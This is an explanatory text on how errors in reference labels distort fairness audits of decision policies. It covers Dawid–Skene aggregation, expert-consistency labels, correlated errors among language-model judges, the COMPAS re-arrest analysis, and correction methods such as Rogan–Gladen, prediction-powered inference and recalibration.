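When several judges label each case as 1 or 0, the simplest way to combine their labels is a majority vote, which treats all judges as equally accurate. The Dawid–Skene model estimates each judge's accuracy and the correct labels together. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) traces the model to a 1979 paper on working out patients' true responses from recorded answers. The judges can also be programs, as in *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022).

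Let p be the share of cases with Y = 1. Each judge has a *sensitivity* a, the share of true 1s the judge labels 1, and a *specificity* b, the share of true 0s the judge labels 0. The model assumes that judges err independently once the true answer is fixed. The probability that a case has Y = 1 is then

p × A / [p × A + (1 − p) × B].

A is the product of one factor per judge, which is a if the judge said 1 and 1 − a if the judge said 0. B is the same kind of product, but each factor is 1 − b if the judge said 1 and b if the judge said 0.

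Suppose half of all posts break the rules, and three moderators make independent errors. One is right 95% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time. If only the most accurate moderator flags a post, the probability of those votes is 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.152 if the post breaks the rules and 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.018 if it doesn't. The post therefore has a 0.152 / (0.152 + 0.018) ≈ 89% chance of breaking the rules, even though most of the moderators didn't flag it.

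The auditor doesn't know a, b or p at the start and estimates them in a loop.

1. Give each case a starting probability, such as the share of judges who said 1.
2. Average these probabilities to estimate p. Estimate each judge's sensitivity and specificity as if the probabilities were right, counting a case with a probability of 0.67 as 0.67 of a true 1 and 0.33 of a true 0.
3. Use the formula to recalculate each case's probability.
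4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three moderators label 1,000 posts. Of these, 260 get three flags, 240 get two, 240 get one and 260 get none, and each moderator is outvoted equally often. The first pass estimates each moderator's accuracy at 79%, and further passes bring the estimate to 80%, where it stays.

The loop can settle on a poor solution, so the auditor should run it from several starting points. It can also settle on a mirror-image solution in which every judge is usually wrong, which is why *SkillAggregation* (2024) starts all accuracies above 50%. Its printed formula omits p, which amounts to assuming that 1s and 0s are equally common. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and two of them flag a post, that formula gives an 80% chance that the post breaks the rules. The correct figure is 17% if only 5% of posts break them.

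Yes-or-no labels from two judges provide only three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns, so fitting it requires extra information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined labels from two language models this way and started the loop from 400 human labels.

### How a shared mistake looks like certainty

Suppose three moderators label 2,000 posts, half of which break the rules. Each moderator misses 10% of the bad posts, independently of the others. Of the 1,000 harmless posts, 100 contain a slur that members of a minority use among themselves in a friendly way. All three moderators label these as abuse and make no other mistakes on harmless posts.

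| Moderators who flag the post | Breaks the rules | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 729 | 100 |
| Two | 243 | 0 |
| One | 27 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 900 |

Of the 829 posts that all three moderators flag, 12% are harmless. But the Dawid–Skene model can fit the moderators' agreement only by estimating that they almost never flag a harmless post. It estimates their specificity at 99.9% instead of the true 90%, and gives each of those 829 posts an almost 100% probability of being harmful.

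An audit that uses these labels will not detect the same mistake in a policy. Suppose members of the minority wrote 500 of the harmless posts, including the 100 mislabeled as violations, and an automated filter removes only those 100 of the harmless posts. If we count removal as selection, the filter's FPR for this group is 20%. The auditor would measure it as zero, because the labels count all 100 removals as correct.

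Judges can make the same mistakes without sharing a prejudice, because some cases are harder than others and most judges will get those wrong more often. The model leaves out these differences in difficulty. As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, it assumes that a judge's answer depends on a case only through its true label.

### Decisions on which experts consistently agree

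Many organisations have no panel of judges, only records of past decisions, each made by one member of staff. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) use such records to infer which cases experts would agree on.

1. Fit a model that predicts the expert's decision from the recorded features.
2. Select the cases for which it predicts one decision with a probability of at least, say, 95%.
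3. Calculate how each prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more. Drop the cases whose predictions depend heavily on one or a few experts.
4. Use the experts' decision as the label for the remaining cases and the recorded outcome for all others.

The method was developed for a child-maltreatment hotline, whose recorded outcome was whether a child was later placed outside the home. Call workers also send investigators to children who are at risk but can safely stay with their families, and the recorded outcome misses those children. The method can also label calls that staff consistently decide not to investigate, which have no recorded outcome. Information missing from the file is less of a problem here than elsewhere, because if the file alone predicts a decision almost perfectly, the experts can't have relied much on anything else.

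The main objection to treating expert agreement as a label is that experts can agree because they share a bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this with 20 simulated experts deciding which emergency patients needed priority. A model trained on recorded outcomes alone had an AUC of about 0.80. Adding the experts' consistent decisions still raised the AUC slightly, to 0.82, when half of the experts denied priority to every woman, but lowered it to 0.60 when all of them did.

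An auditor can't tell from past decisions alone which situation applies. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking how much the new labels change the gap in selection rates between groups. The change was 59 percentage points when all the experts shared the bias, compared with 10 to 21 points in the three milder cases. A large change is only a warning of shared bias, because better labels can also change the gap, as they did when Obermeyer and colleagues used illness instead of cost as the label.

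These labels can't show mistakes that all the experts make, so the method is safer for auditing a policy that other people designed than for auditing the experts themselves. This holds only where there is independent reason to trust the experts.

### Language models as labellers

A language model can label thousands of cases much more cheaply than a panel of experts, but its errors tend to run in one direction. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on abusive posts in which some models trained to follow instructions labelled too few posts as abusive, while models with further training on human feedback, such as GPT-3.5, labelled too many. The direction stayed the same across datasets and prompts, so running a model repeatedly or rewording the question may not remove the error. Those models are now old, so an auditor has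 to measure the direction again for a current one.

Models may also supply a label when the text contains no evidence for it. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three models short texts about people with the names of 995 public figures, and told them to use only what the text stated or clearly implied. When a text gave no evidence of the person's occupation, for instance saying only that they had joined a choir, the correct label was "cannot determine". GPT-5.6 Luna instead gave the public figure's real occupation in 17% of these cases, but never did so for invented names. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did not make this mistake, and no model made it when the text contradicted what was known about the public figure.

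Checking the labels against facts would not expose the problem, because 98.6% of GPT-5.6 Luna's unsupported labels were true of the famous person. The gap between famous and invented names also depended on the wording of the prompt. Warning that inaccurate annotators would lose their place on the project, as an auditor might do to encourage care, widened the gap from 17 to 26 points. Promising a bonus for specific answers widened it to 29.

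Few job applicants are famous, but two other results apply more widely. When there was little evidence about an applicant, a famous name raised Gemini's average rating of leadership suitability by 0.28 points, from 1.08 on a ten-point scale. All three models also sometimes guessed gender from ordinary names, despite being told to use only the text.

Using several models helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much information a panel provides with the formula

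effective number of judges = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ],

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. For ten judges built from smaller open models, ρ was 0.206, so they were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their ρ was 0.56. They were worth only 1.4 judges and made the same mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

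Models from different companies may still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, but also when they were more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). Adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but a majority vote of all eleven was right less often than a vote of the original three (91.5% compared with 93.3%). Using a different type of system may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model, and that both scored work lower than human raters did.

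Shared errors matter most when the audited policy is itself a language model. Suppose a screening model and a labelling model each misclassify 10% of applicants. The labels will contradict 90 of every 100 wrong decisions if the two models' errors are independent, but only about 40 if the errors have a correlation of 0.56.

### Noise and disagreement about the rule

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide labelling error into parts caused by the difficulty of the case, the judge's lasting tendencies, and temporary influences such as tiredness. They also allow for tasks on which judges can give different correct answers because they understand the question differently.

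Asking the same judges to label some cases twice helps separate passing noise, where a judge changes her own answer, from stable disagreement, where two judges each repeat their answers and still differ. In the cardiac arrest study, experts usually repeated their earlier answer, but in 19% of cases the answers within a group were at least three categories apart. Passing noise therefore probably explains little of that disagreement. Repetition can't show whether one expert is biased or the experts interpret the evidence differently, so the auditor also needs their reasons.

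Adding judges makes labels less noisy but can't settle what a rule means. Suppose a company hasn't decided whether its ban on harassment covers insults to politicians, and 60% of its moderators think it does. A majority vote of three randomly chosen moderators will label such a post a violation 65% of the time, and a vote of 101 will do so about 98% of the time, because a larger panel is more likely to return the more popular reading.

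The auditor should ask the company to choose a reading of the rule, or report results under both. Suppose 700 of 1,000 removed posts clearly broke the rule, 100 clearly didn't, and 200 insulted politicians. Then 10% of the removals were wrong under the broad reading, which covers those insults, and 30% were wrong under the narrow one.

### Rules for collecting the labels

Labellers should not see the policy's decision or its consequences, because either may influence their answer. Elmer and colleagues could not easily hide that their patients had died, but an auditor of a hiring tool can mix approved and rejected applications and remove the scores. Labellers should also answer before they discuss a case, because a confident colleague can persuade the others to accept a mistaken answer.

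Labellers should not see the person's group either, or details that reveal it, such as a name. In Wang and Song's experiment, replacing names with a neutral marker eliminated the unsupported occupation labels. A reminder that the person might only share a celebrity's name also eliminated them, but it made GPT-5.6 Luna worse at recording gender when the text stated it. Sometimes the person's group is part of the evidence, as when judging whether a slur is used in a friendly way. The auditor can then have separate labellers judge the posts with and without that information and compare the results.

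Every labeller should be able to answer "cannot tell" without penalty. Suppose a tool approved 240 qualified applicants, and a panel reviewing the applicants it rejected finds that 60 were qualified and cannot tell for another 40. The true positive rate (TPR) is 80% if none of those 40 was qualified and 71% if all were. Dropping the 40 also gives 80%, so an auditor who drops unclear cases in effect assumes that the tool was right to reject them.

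The auditor should keep each judge's label and reasons, along with the exact model version and prompt if the judge is a language model. The majority vote alone doesn't show whether the panel was unanimous or divided. With the separate labels, the auditor can estimate each judge's error rates from a small set of trusted labels, and recalculate the results if the organisation later clarifies its rule.

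## How errors in the labels distort the audit

Every method described so far gives some people the wrong label. How much this distorts the audit depends less on the number of wrong labels than on which people receive them. Random errors make a good policy look worse than it is. When the labels repeat the policy's own mistakes, the audit counts those mistakes as correct, and the policy looks better than it is. Either kind of error can also hide a real gap between groups or make one appear where none exists.

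### Errors unrelated to the decision

Take everyone in one group with S = 1. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of them who really have Y = 1. Suppose that, among people with the same Y, the policy selects those with wrong labels as often as those with right ones. It then selects the correctly labelled people at its true TPR and the others at its true FPR, so

measured TPR = PPV × TPR + (1 − PPV) × FPR.

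The same reasoning works for people with S = 0. If the *negative predictive value* (NPV) is the share of them who really have Y = 0, then

measured FPR = NPV × FPR + (1 − NPV) × TPR.

Subtracting one from the other gives

measured TPR − measured FPR = (PPV + NPV − 1) × (TPR − FPR).

*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) gives equivalent equations and adds the condition that the shares of wrong labels among the 1s and among the 0s sum to less than one. Otherwise the labels are no better than chance. Under that condition, both measured rates lie between the true ones, so the gap between them shrinks. Errors of this kind therefore can't make a policy that does better than random selection look better than it is.

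The formulas assume that errors in the labels are unrelated to the decision. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* makes the same assumption for medical tests and considers it reasonable when the two tests work by different mechanisms. By that standard, an auditor could defend the assumption if a hiring model reads CVs and the label is based on a supervised work sample, but it would be hard to defend if the label came from a second model reading the same CVs.

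### A false gap between groups

The PPV depends on how common the target label is. If p is the share of the group with Y = 1, then

PPV = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

Two groups can therefore have equally accurate labels and very different PPVs. Suppose that in both groups a policy has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, and the surrogate has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%.

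| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Y = 1 | 500 | 100 |
| S = 1, correctly | 450 | 90 |
| S = 1, wrongly | 50 | 90 |
| PPV | 90% | 50% |
| Selected, among those with S = 1 | 360 + 10 = 370 | 72 + 18 = 90 |
| Measured TPR | 74% | 50% |
| Measured FPR | 26% | 21% |

The auditor finds a 24-point TPR gap, but the true gap is zero. In group B, half the people labeled positive are actually negative and don't belong in the TPR calculation. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

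The same labels can hide a real gap. If the policy's true TPR in group A were 53%, its measured TPR would be 50% in both groups, and the audit would miss a true difference of 27 points.

When the target label is common, as repayment usually is, label errors distort the FPR instead. If 90% of one group and 50% of the other would repay, the measured FPRs are 50% and 26%, although the true FPR is 20% for both. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* reports that, for classifiers in general, these measured rates vary with how common the target is when the reference labels contain errors.

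An auditor who mainly cares about the TPR should therefore prefer a surrogate that rarely labels a true 0 as 1, even if it misses many true 1s. Raising the specificity in the example from 90% to 99% cuts the false gap from 24 points to 5. If the specificity is 100%, the measured TPR is correct regardless of the sensitivity, as long as the misses are unrelated to the decision.

Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of random label errors in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*. They kept each model fixed, flipped up to 30% of the test labels at random and recalculated its calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from actual frequencies. In an income-prediction task, flipping 10% of the labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%. On every dataset, the change was larger in the smallest group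 than in the largest.

Adebayo and colleagues attribute this to group size, but the formulas for the measured TPR and FPR don't include group size. A small group makes those rates less precise, whereas a systematic difference like the one in the table comes from how common the target label is. Collecting more cases from a small group may therefore leave the gap unchanged.

### Errors that follow the decision

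Suppose an auditor builds a surrogate partly from the policy's own score. For simplicity, let the label equal Y for a randomly chosen half of the people and copy the policy's decision for the other half. With the policy above, this surrogate also has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% in both groups, but the audit results are very different.

| | Measured TPR, group A | Measured TPR, group B |
|---|---|---|
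| Correct labels | 80% | 80% |
| 90% accurate, errors unrelated to the decision | 74% | 50% |
| 90% accurate, errors copied from the decision | 90% | 94% |
| Every label copied from the decision | 100% | 100% |

In the last row the measured FPR is 0, so the policy looks perfect, but the audit contains no information about it. Between these extremes, an auditor who knows only that the labels are 90% accurate can't tell even whether the measured FPR is too high or too low. The auditor also needs to know whether the wrong labels agree with the policy.

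Label errors can correlate with the decisions being audited even when nobody has copied a score. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a new test detects 80% of cases, while the reference test used to judge it detects only half but never raises a false alarm. If the two tests err independently, the new test appears to detect 80% of cases. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among people who are ill, it appears to detect 96%, because both tests tend to miss the same patients. A lending policy and an auditor's repayment model could share mistakes in the same way if both use postcodes. Circular priors in reject inference are an extreme case of such shared errors.

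At the far end is a policy that tracks the surrogate and has no further information about the target. The formulas then run backwards:

TPR = sensitivity × measured TPR + (1 − sensitivity) × measured FPR

FPR = (1 − specificity) × measured TPR + specificity × measured FPR.

In this case the actual rates lie between the measured ones, so the audit makes the policy look more accurate than it is. If the labels have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, a measured true positive rate of 80% and false positive rate of 20% correspond to actual rates of 74% and 26%. Equal measured rates can also hide a difference between groups. If both groups have these measured rates but the labels' sensitivity is 90% in one and 60% in the other, the actual true positive rates are 74% and 56%.

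*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) derives these backward formulas for any model trained on the faulty labels, which is too broad. The paper also assumes that the errors are random once the true label and the group are known. A model can't predict random errors on new cases, even if it learned from labels that contained them, so the earlier formulas apply in that case. The backward formulas require errors that the policy can predict from its features. A model trained on medical cost meets this requirement fairly well, since patients who rarely see a doctor have low costs and get low scores.

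### When the decision changes the label

Sometimes the decision itself causes errors in the labels. Patients in a care-management programme see nurses and doctors more often, which raises their costs whether or not they are seriously ill. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues looked for this effect when they revisited Obermeyer and colleagues' audit and compared cost as a label with patients' medical need (*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, 2023).

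| | Not enrolled | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the cost label | 61% | 87% |
| Specificity of the cost label | 63% | 36% |

Suppose 1,000 of 2,000 patients are in need, and the programme enrols 200 of them and 100 of the others. Its true TPR is 20% and its true FPR is 10%. With labels this accurate, the measured rates are 22% and 7%. If the labels of enrolled patients were only as accurate as everyone else's, the measured rates would be 16% and 14%. Enrolment raises costs, which makes it look as though the programme enrolled the right people.

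Closer supervision may not explain the whole difference, because enrolled patients are probably sicker than others also labeled "in need". Either way, an auditor should estimate a label's accuracy separately for people who received each decision.

Guerdan and colleagues build this into a method for training models. Each decision gets its own pair of error rates, so that among people with given features who received it,

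chance that S = 1 = sensitivity × chance that Y = 1 + (1 − specificity) × chance that Y = 0.

This equation has two unknown error rates, and the developer needs two outside facts to find them. Suppose an office wants to know which untrained jobseekers are out of work. Its records wrongly list 5% of those known to have jobs as out of work, so the specificity is 95%. In a reliable survey, 30% of all untrained jobseekers are out of work, while the records list 26%. False entries make up 3.5 of those 26 points, which is 5% of the 70% who have jobs. The remaining 22.5 points are correct entries, so the records identify 75% of the people who are out of work.

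The method also needs data that are free of confounding and in which everyone had some chance of each decision. In a simulation with 60,000 cases, Guerdan and colleagues mislabeled 40% of the true 1s among untreated people as 0s and then compared several models.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Allows for the decision but not the label errors | 51% |
| Has correct labels but ignores the decision | 62% |
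| Corrects for both, with estimated error rates | 69% |
| Corrects for both, with known error rates | 74% |
| Has the true outcomes | 77% |

Fixing only one of the two problems left most of the damage. But when the labels were wrong equally often in both directions, the model that ignored label errors did as well as the corrected one, because these errors don't change which outcome is more likely.

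The method's weak point is its reliance on outside facts. In tests on data from an Oregon health-insurance lottery and an American job-training experiment, again with artificial label errors, the method did badly whenever it assumed that some people were certain to have the outcome. That assumption was false in the Oregon data, where even the people at highest risk had only about an 85% chance of the outcome.

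Label errors also affect audits that estimate error rates from uplift. If the labels are equally accurate under both decisions, then

measured uplift = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true uplift.

The TPR formula for a treatment that harms nobody divides one uplift by another, so this factor cancels and the TPR is correct, as long as the labels are also equally accurate for people the policy would select and for the rest. The factor does not cancel in the FPR formula, so label errors can still distort the FPR.

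Label errors are more dangerous when their rate differs between trained and untrained people. Suppose a course has no effect, and half of each group finds work. If the office's records catch 95% of the jobs that trained people find, because they have to report back, but only 80% of the jobs that untrained people find, employment will appear to be 47.5% with training and 40% without. The auditor would then attribute the 7.5-point difference to the course and calculate a TPR, even though the course has no responders.

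### Labels that are worse for one group

Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, set out to audit speech-recognition software from Amazon, Google and Microsoft in India. They recorded 112 students from rural and urban areas who spoke English as a second language. Freelancers transcribed the recordings, and the software's error rate was the number of words it got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words in the human transcript.

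With the raw transcripts, the software seemed to do much worse for rural speakers. The researchers then checked the transcripts in two rounds, first undoing the transcribers' grammatical corrections and paraphrases, then restoring filler words and half-finished words. This lowered the error rate for rural speakers but not for urban speakers, and the gap disappeared.

The rural students made more grammatical mistakes in English. The transcribers, who came from cities, corrected these automatically despite instructions not to, while the software transcribed the words as spoken. If a student says "she go to market" and the transcriber writes "she goes to the market", software that recognises every word correctly gets an error rate of 40% (two errors in five words).

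The sample was small, and Mishra and Gorana don't report hiding the speakers' backgrounds from the people who cleaned the transcripts. But the explanation is specific, and anyone with the recordings could check it. Buying more transcripts from the same kind of transcriber would have reproduced the false gap.

### Re-arrest as a label for reoffending

Listening to the recordings again settled the question in India, but courts have no equivalent check for crimes that the police never discovered. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) therefore ask how much a conclusion would change under different amounts of label error.

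Their main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Y = 1 means that a defendant commits a new crime, S = 1 means that the police arrest the defendant for one, and "selected" means rated high risk. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS had a higher FPR and a higher TPR for Black defendants than for white defendants. Some people attributed these gaps to different re-arrest rates and thought the gaps would disappear if both groups reoffended equally often.

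Fogliato and colleagues tested that idea by supposing that some white defendants reoffended without being caught. They assumed that nobody was arrested for a crime they did not commit and, for simplicity, that the labels of Black defendants were correct. Black and white defendants would then have equal reoffending rates if 12% of all white defendants had reoffended undetected.

For white defendants, COMPAS had a measured TPR of 52% and an FPR of 23%. *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) lists their re-arrest rate as 39%. So out of 1,000 white defendants, the police re-arrested about 390. COMPAS had rated 203 of those 390 high risk, along with 140 of the other 610. If 120 of those 610 reoffended without being re-arrested, their effect on the two rates depends on how COMPAS rated them.

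| Hidden reoffenders rated high risk | True TPR | True FPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203/510 = 40% | 140/490 = 29% |
| 52%, the same as those re-arrested | 52% | 16% |
| All | 323/510 = 63% | 20/490 = 4% |

In the middle row, errors are unrelated to the decision. Nobody is wrongly labelled 1, so the measured TPR is correct and only the FPR changes.

To move closer to the higher Black rates, the white true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) would both have to rise. Counting hidden reoffenders raises the TPR only if COMPAS rated more than 52% of them high risk, and raises the FPR only if it rated fewer than 23% of them high risk. Both can't be true, so equal reoffending would not remove both disparities. Fogliato and colleagues also think COMPAS was unlikely to have identified hidden reoffenders better than those the police caught. If it did not, the true TPR gap is at least as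 large as the measured one.

Defenders of COMPAS pointed out that Black and white defendants with the same score had similar re-arrest rates. But a standard statistical test would reject this finding if just 20 white defendants, all at the eighth of ten score levels, had reoffended without being arrested. In data from Pennsylvania, a tool that Fogliato and colleagues built seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. That result could disappear if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

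These are the smallest numbers that could change the result, and they would do so only if the hidden reoffenders had particular scores. An auditor should compare them with outside evidence on arrests. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. The limited evidence on violent crime suggests that unequal enforcement is not a major factor in arrests. Re-arrest for a violent crime may therefore be a safer label for comparing races than re-arrest for any crime, though an audit that uses it covers only violent reoffending.

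*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of analysis into a general tool. The auditor draws a diagram of what may have influenced the labels and sets a limit on the share of wrong ones. A computer then searches for the largest and smallest gap consistent with both. The tool reproduced the COMPAS bounds. It also handles other assumptions, such as errors in the opposite direction, and several problems at once.

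Across 14 standard datasets, a few wrong labels were often enough to make a fairness measure uninformative. Differences in selection rates were the most robust, as expected, since they don't depend on labels. In a widely used income dataset, the gap in error rates could be as large as possible with up to 5% of labels wrong and 5% of people missing.

That result is less surprising given that women earning over $50,000 make up less than 4% of the people in that dataset. If the audit compares men with women and allows 5% of the labels to be wrong, every one of those women could be mislabeled. An auditor who can rule out errors concentrated in this way will get much narrower bounds. Fawkes and colleagues advise starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others one at a time, because an unrealistic assumption can give false reassurance.

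### Intervals that are too narrow

Label errors also make an audit look more precise than it is, because software that calculates a confidence interval treats imputed labels as observed ones, even though no one observed whether the rejected applicants would have repaid or defaulted.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and approves 650, of which 585 repay. To learn about the 350 it would otherwise reject, it lends to 50 of them at random, and 30 repay. The auditor assumes the other 300 would also repay at a rate of 60%, which gives 210 repayers among the 350. The TPR is 585 out of 795, or 74%. Its margin of error is 5.1 points, rather than the 3.1 given by the usual formula for a percentage, because the repayment rate of the 300 is estimated from only 50 loans.

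Repeated draws, which statisticians call *multiple imputation*, can repair this.

1. Draw a plausible repayment rate, for example by resampling the 50 loans with replacement and recalculating the rate.
2. Use that rate to draw a label at random for each of the 300 applicants.
3. Calculate the TPR and its usual variance (the square of its standard error).
4. Repeat these steps m times, where m might be 20 or more, and average the TPRs.
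5. Add the two sources of uncertainty:

total variance = average usual variance + (1 + 1/m) × variance of the TPR between draws.

Auditors are most likely to skip the first step. If they keep the rate at 60% and redraw only the labels, the margin is 3.4 points, hardly better than before. The Bayesian evaluation method for scorecards has this weakness when the auditor uses a single prior.

The usual formula understates the margin of error more as the audit grows. With 100,000 applications and the same 50 random loans, it gives a margin of 0.3 points, while the correct margin is still about 4.4 because the extra applications add no information about how rejected applicants repay. To compare groups, the auditor should draw a separate rate for each group in each round or, if both sets of labels depend on the same rate, draw one rate and use it for both.

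Repeated draws account only for uncertainty that the imputation model includes. If the lender had picked the 50 most promising applicants instead of choosing at random, every draw would use a repayment rate that was too high, and the interval would be centred on the wrong TPR. Redrawing labels also doesn't correct the false 24-point gap unless the auditor has an estimate of how often the surrogate is wrong in each group.

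## Correcting the audit with a small set of trusted labels

The example policy in the last section had a true TPR of 80% in both groups, but labels that were 90% accurate made the TPR look like 74% in group A and 50% in group B. A few hundred trusted labels can remove this false gap by showing how often the surrogate errs and in which direction. The auditor can then correct the rates calculated from everyone's surrogate labels.

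The corrections below all work on averages, while the TPR is a ratio. Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, deal with this by writing each error rate in terms of a few averages within one group:

TPR = share selected with Y = 1 / share with Y = 1

FPR = (share selected − share selected with Y = 1) / (1 − share with Y = 1).

The auditor corrects the averages first and then divides.

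### Inverting the error rates

The *Rogan–Gladen* correction dates from 1978, when its authors used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It needs the surrogate's sensitivity and specificity:

corrected share = (share with S = 1 + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In group B, the policy selects 26% of people. S = 1 for 18% of people overall and for 34.6% of those selected. Sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90.

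1. The share with Y = 1 is (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.10.
2. Among those selected, it is (0.346 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.308.
3. The share selected with Y = 1 is 0.26 × 0.308 = 0.08.
4. The TPR is 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.80, and the FPR is (0.26 − 0.08) / 0.90 = 0.20.

Step 2 assumes that the surrogate is as accurate for selected people as for everyone else. The last section's surrogate, which copied the policy's decisions for half the people, does not meet this assumption. With its labels, 65% of those selected have S = 1, and the same steps give a TPR of 180%. With such a surrogate, the auditor would have to estimate separate error rates for selected and rejected people.

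### Adding the average error

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) skips sensitivity and specificity. It takes the average surrogate label and adds the average error found in the trusted cases:

corrected average = average S in the audited cases + average of (Y − S) in the trusted cases.

Suppose group B has 10,000 people and the auditor establishes Y for 500 of them, chosen at random. On average, the surrogate S will have wrongly labelled 45 of them as 1 and missed 5 true 1s. The average error, Y − S, is (5 − 45) / 500 = −0.08, so the corrected share of the group with Y = 1 is 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10. The audited system selected 9 of the 45 and 4 of the 5, so the errors among selected people average (4 − 9) / 500 = −0.01 over the whole sample. This corrects the share of the group that is both selected and has Y = 1 from 0.09 to 0.08, and the TPR is again 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.80.

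This correction works even if the surrogate labels' errors depend on the decision, because the auditor measures those errors on a sample of the audited cases. The sample must be random or drawn with known probabilities.

A refinement called PPI++ decides how much to rely on the surrogate:

corrected average = average Y in the trusted cases + λ × (average S in the audited cases − average S in the trusted cases).

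Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 removes the surrogate. The auditor picks the λ that gives the smallest variance.

### Recalibrating the surrogate first

Gao and Gronsbell's method, *Infairness*, replaces each surrogate label with a probability. Within each group, the auditor uses the trusted cases to fit a model of the probability that Y = 1, given the surrogate score, the decision and any other useful features, then applies it to everyone without a trusted label. The TPR is the sum of the predicted probabilities for selected people divided by the sum for the whole group.

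When the surrogate is a yes-or-no label, the simplest such model has four cells.

| Group B | People | Chance that Y = 1 | Expected true 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, S = 1 | 900 | 80% | 720 |
| Selected, S = 0 | 1,700 | 4.7% | 80 |
| Not selected, S = 1 | 900 | 20% | 180 |
| Not selected, S = 0 | 6,500 | 0.3% | 20 |

The TPR is 800 / 1,000, or 80%. If the model left out the decision, it would give everyone with S = 1 the overall 50% chance of being a true 1, whether they were selected or rejected, and the TPR would come out as 47%. Gao and Gronsbell therefore always include the decision and the score in the model. The predictions then match the trusted labels in total and among those selected, which makes the TPR correct in large samples even if the rest of the model is wrong.

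In their own applications, the surrogate is the score of the model under audit. Using these scores directly as labels would make the audit circular. That problem doesn't arise here, because the trusted labels determine how much each score counts as evidence.

### How precise each correction is

All three methods give 80% on average, but with different margins of error. The table assumes 500 trusted labels chosen at random and a very large number of surrogate labels.

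| Method | Margin for the share with Y = 1 | Margin for the TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels only | 2.6 points | 11 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.3 points | 19 points |
| PPI | 2.7 points | 19 points |
| Recalibration by decision and surrogate | 1.7 points | 9 points |

For this group, where half of the surrogate 1s are wrong, two of the three corrections are worse than throwing the surrogate away.

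Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) work out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* when the Rogan–Gladen correction estimates a share more precisely than the same number of trusted labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, it does so only if both exceed about 85%. When both are 90%, the true share must also lie between 17% and 83%. None of the seven language models they tested was accurate enough when judging which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

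*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods. It proves that for yes-or-no labels PPI is always at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as recalibration, the most precise of the methods compared. In simulations with 2,000 cases and 20 to 200 trusted labels, PPI++ and recalibration gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than PPI. Every correction had close to the intended coverage, though Rogan–Gladen was noticeably biased with only 20 trusted labels.

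They then used real votes on pairs of chatbot answers, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used the human labels for a random 10% of the votes as the trusted set and repeated the draw 1,000 times.

| Method | Width of the 90% interval | Intervals containing the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Not comparable | As few as 0% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points | 100% |
| PPI | 35 to 44 points | Slightly over 90% |
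| PPI++ and recalibration | 27 to 30 points | About 90% |

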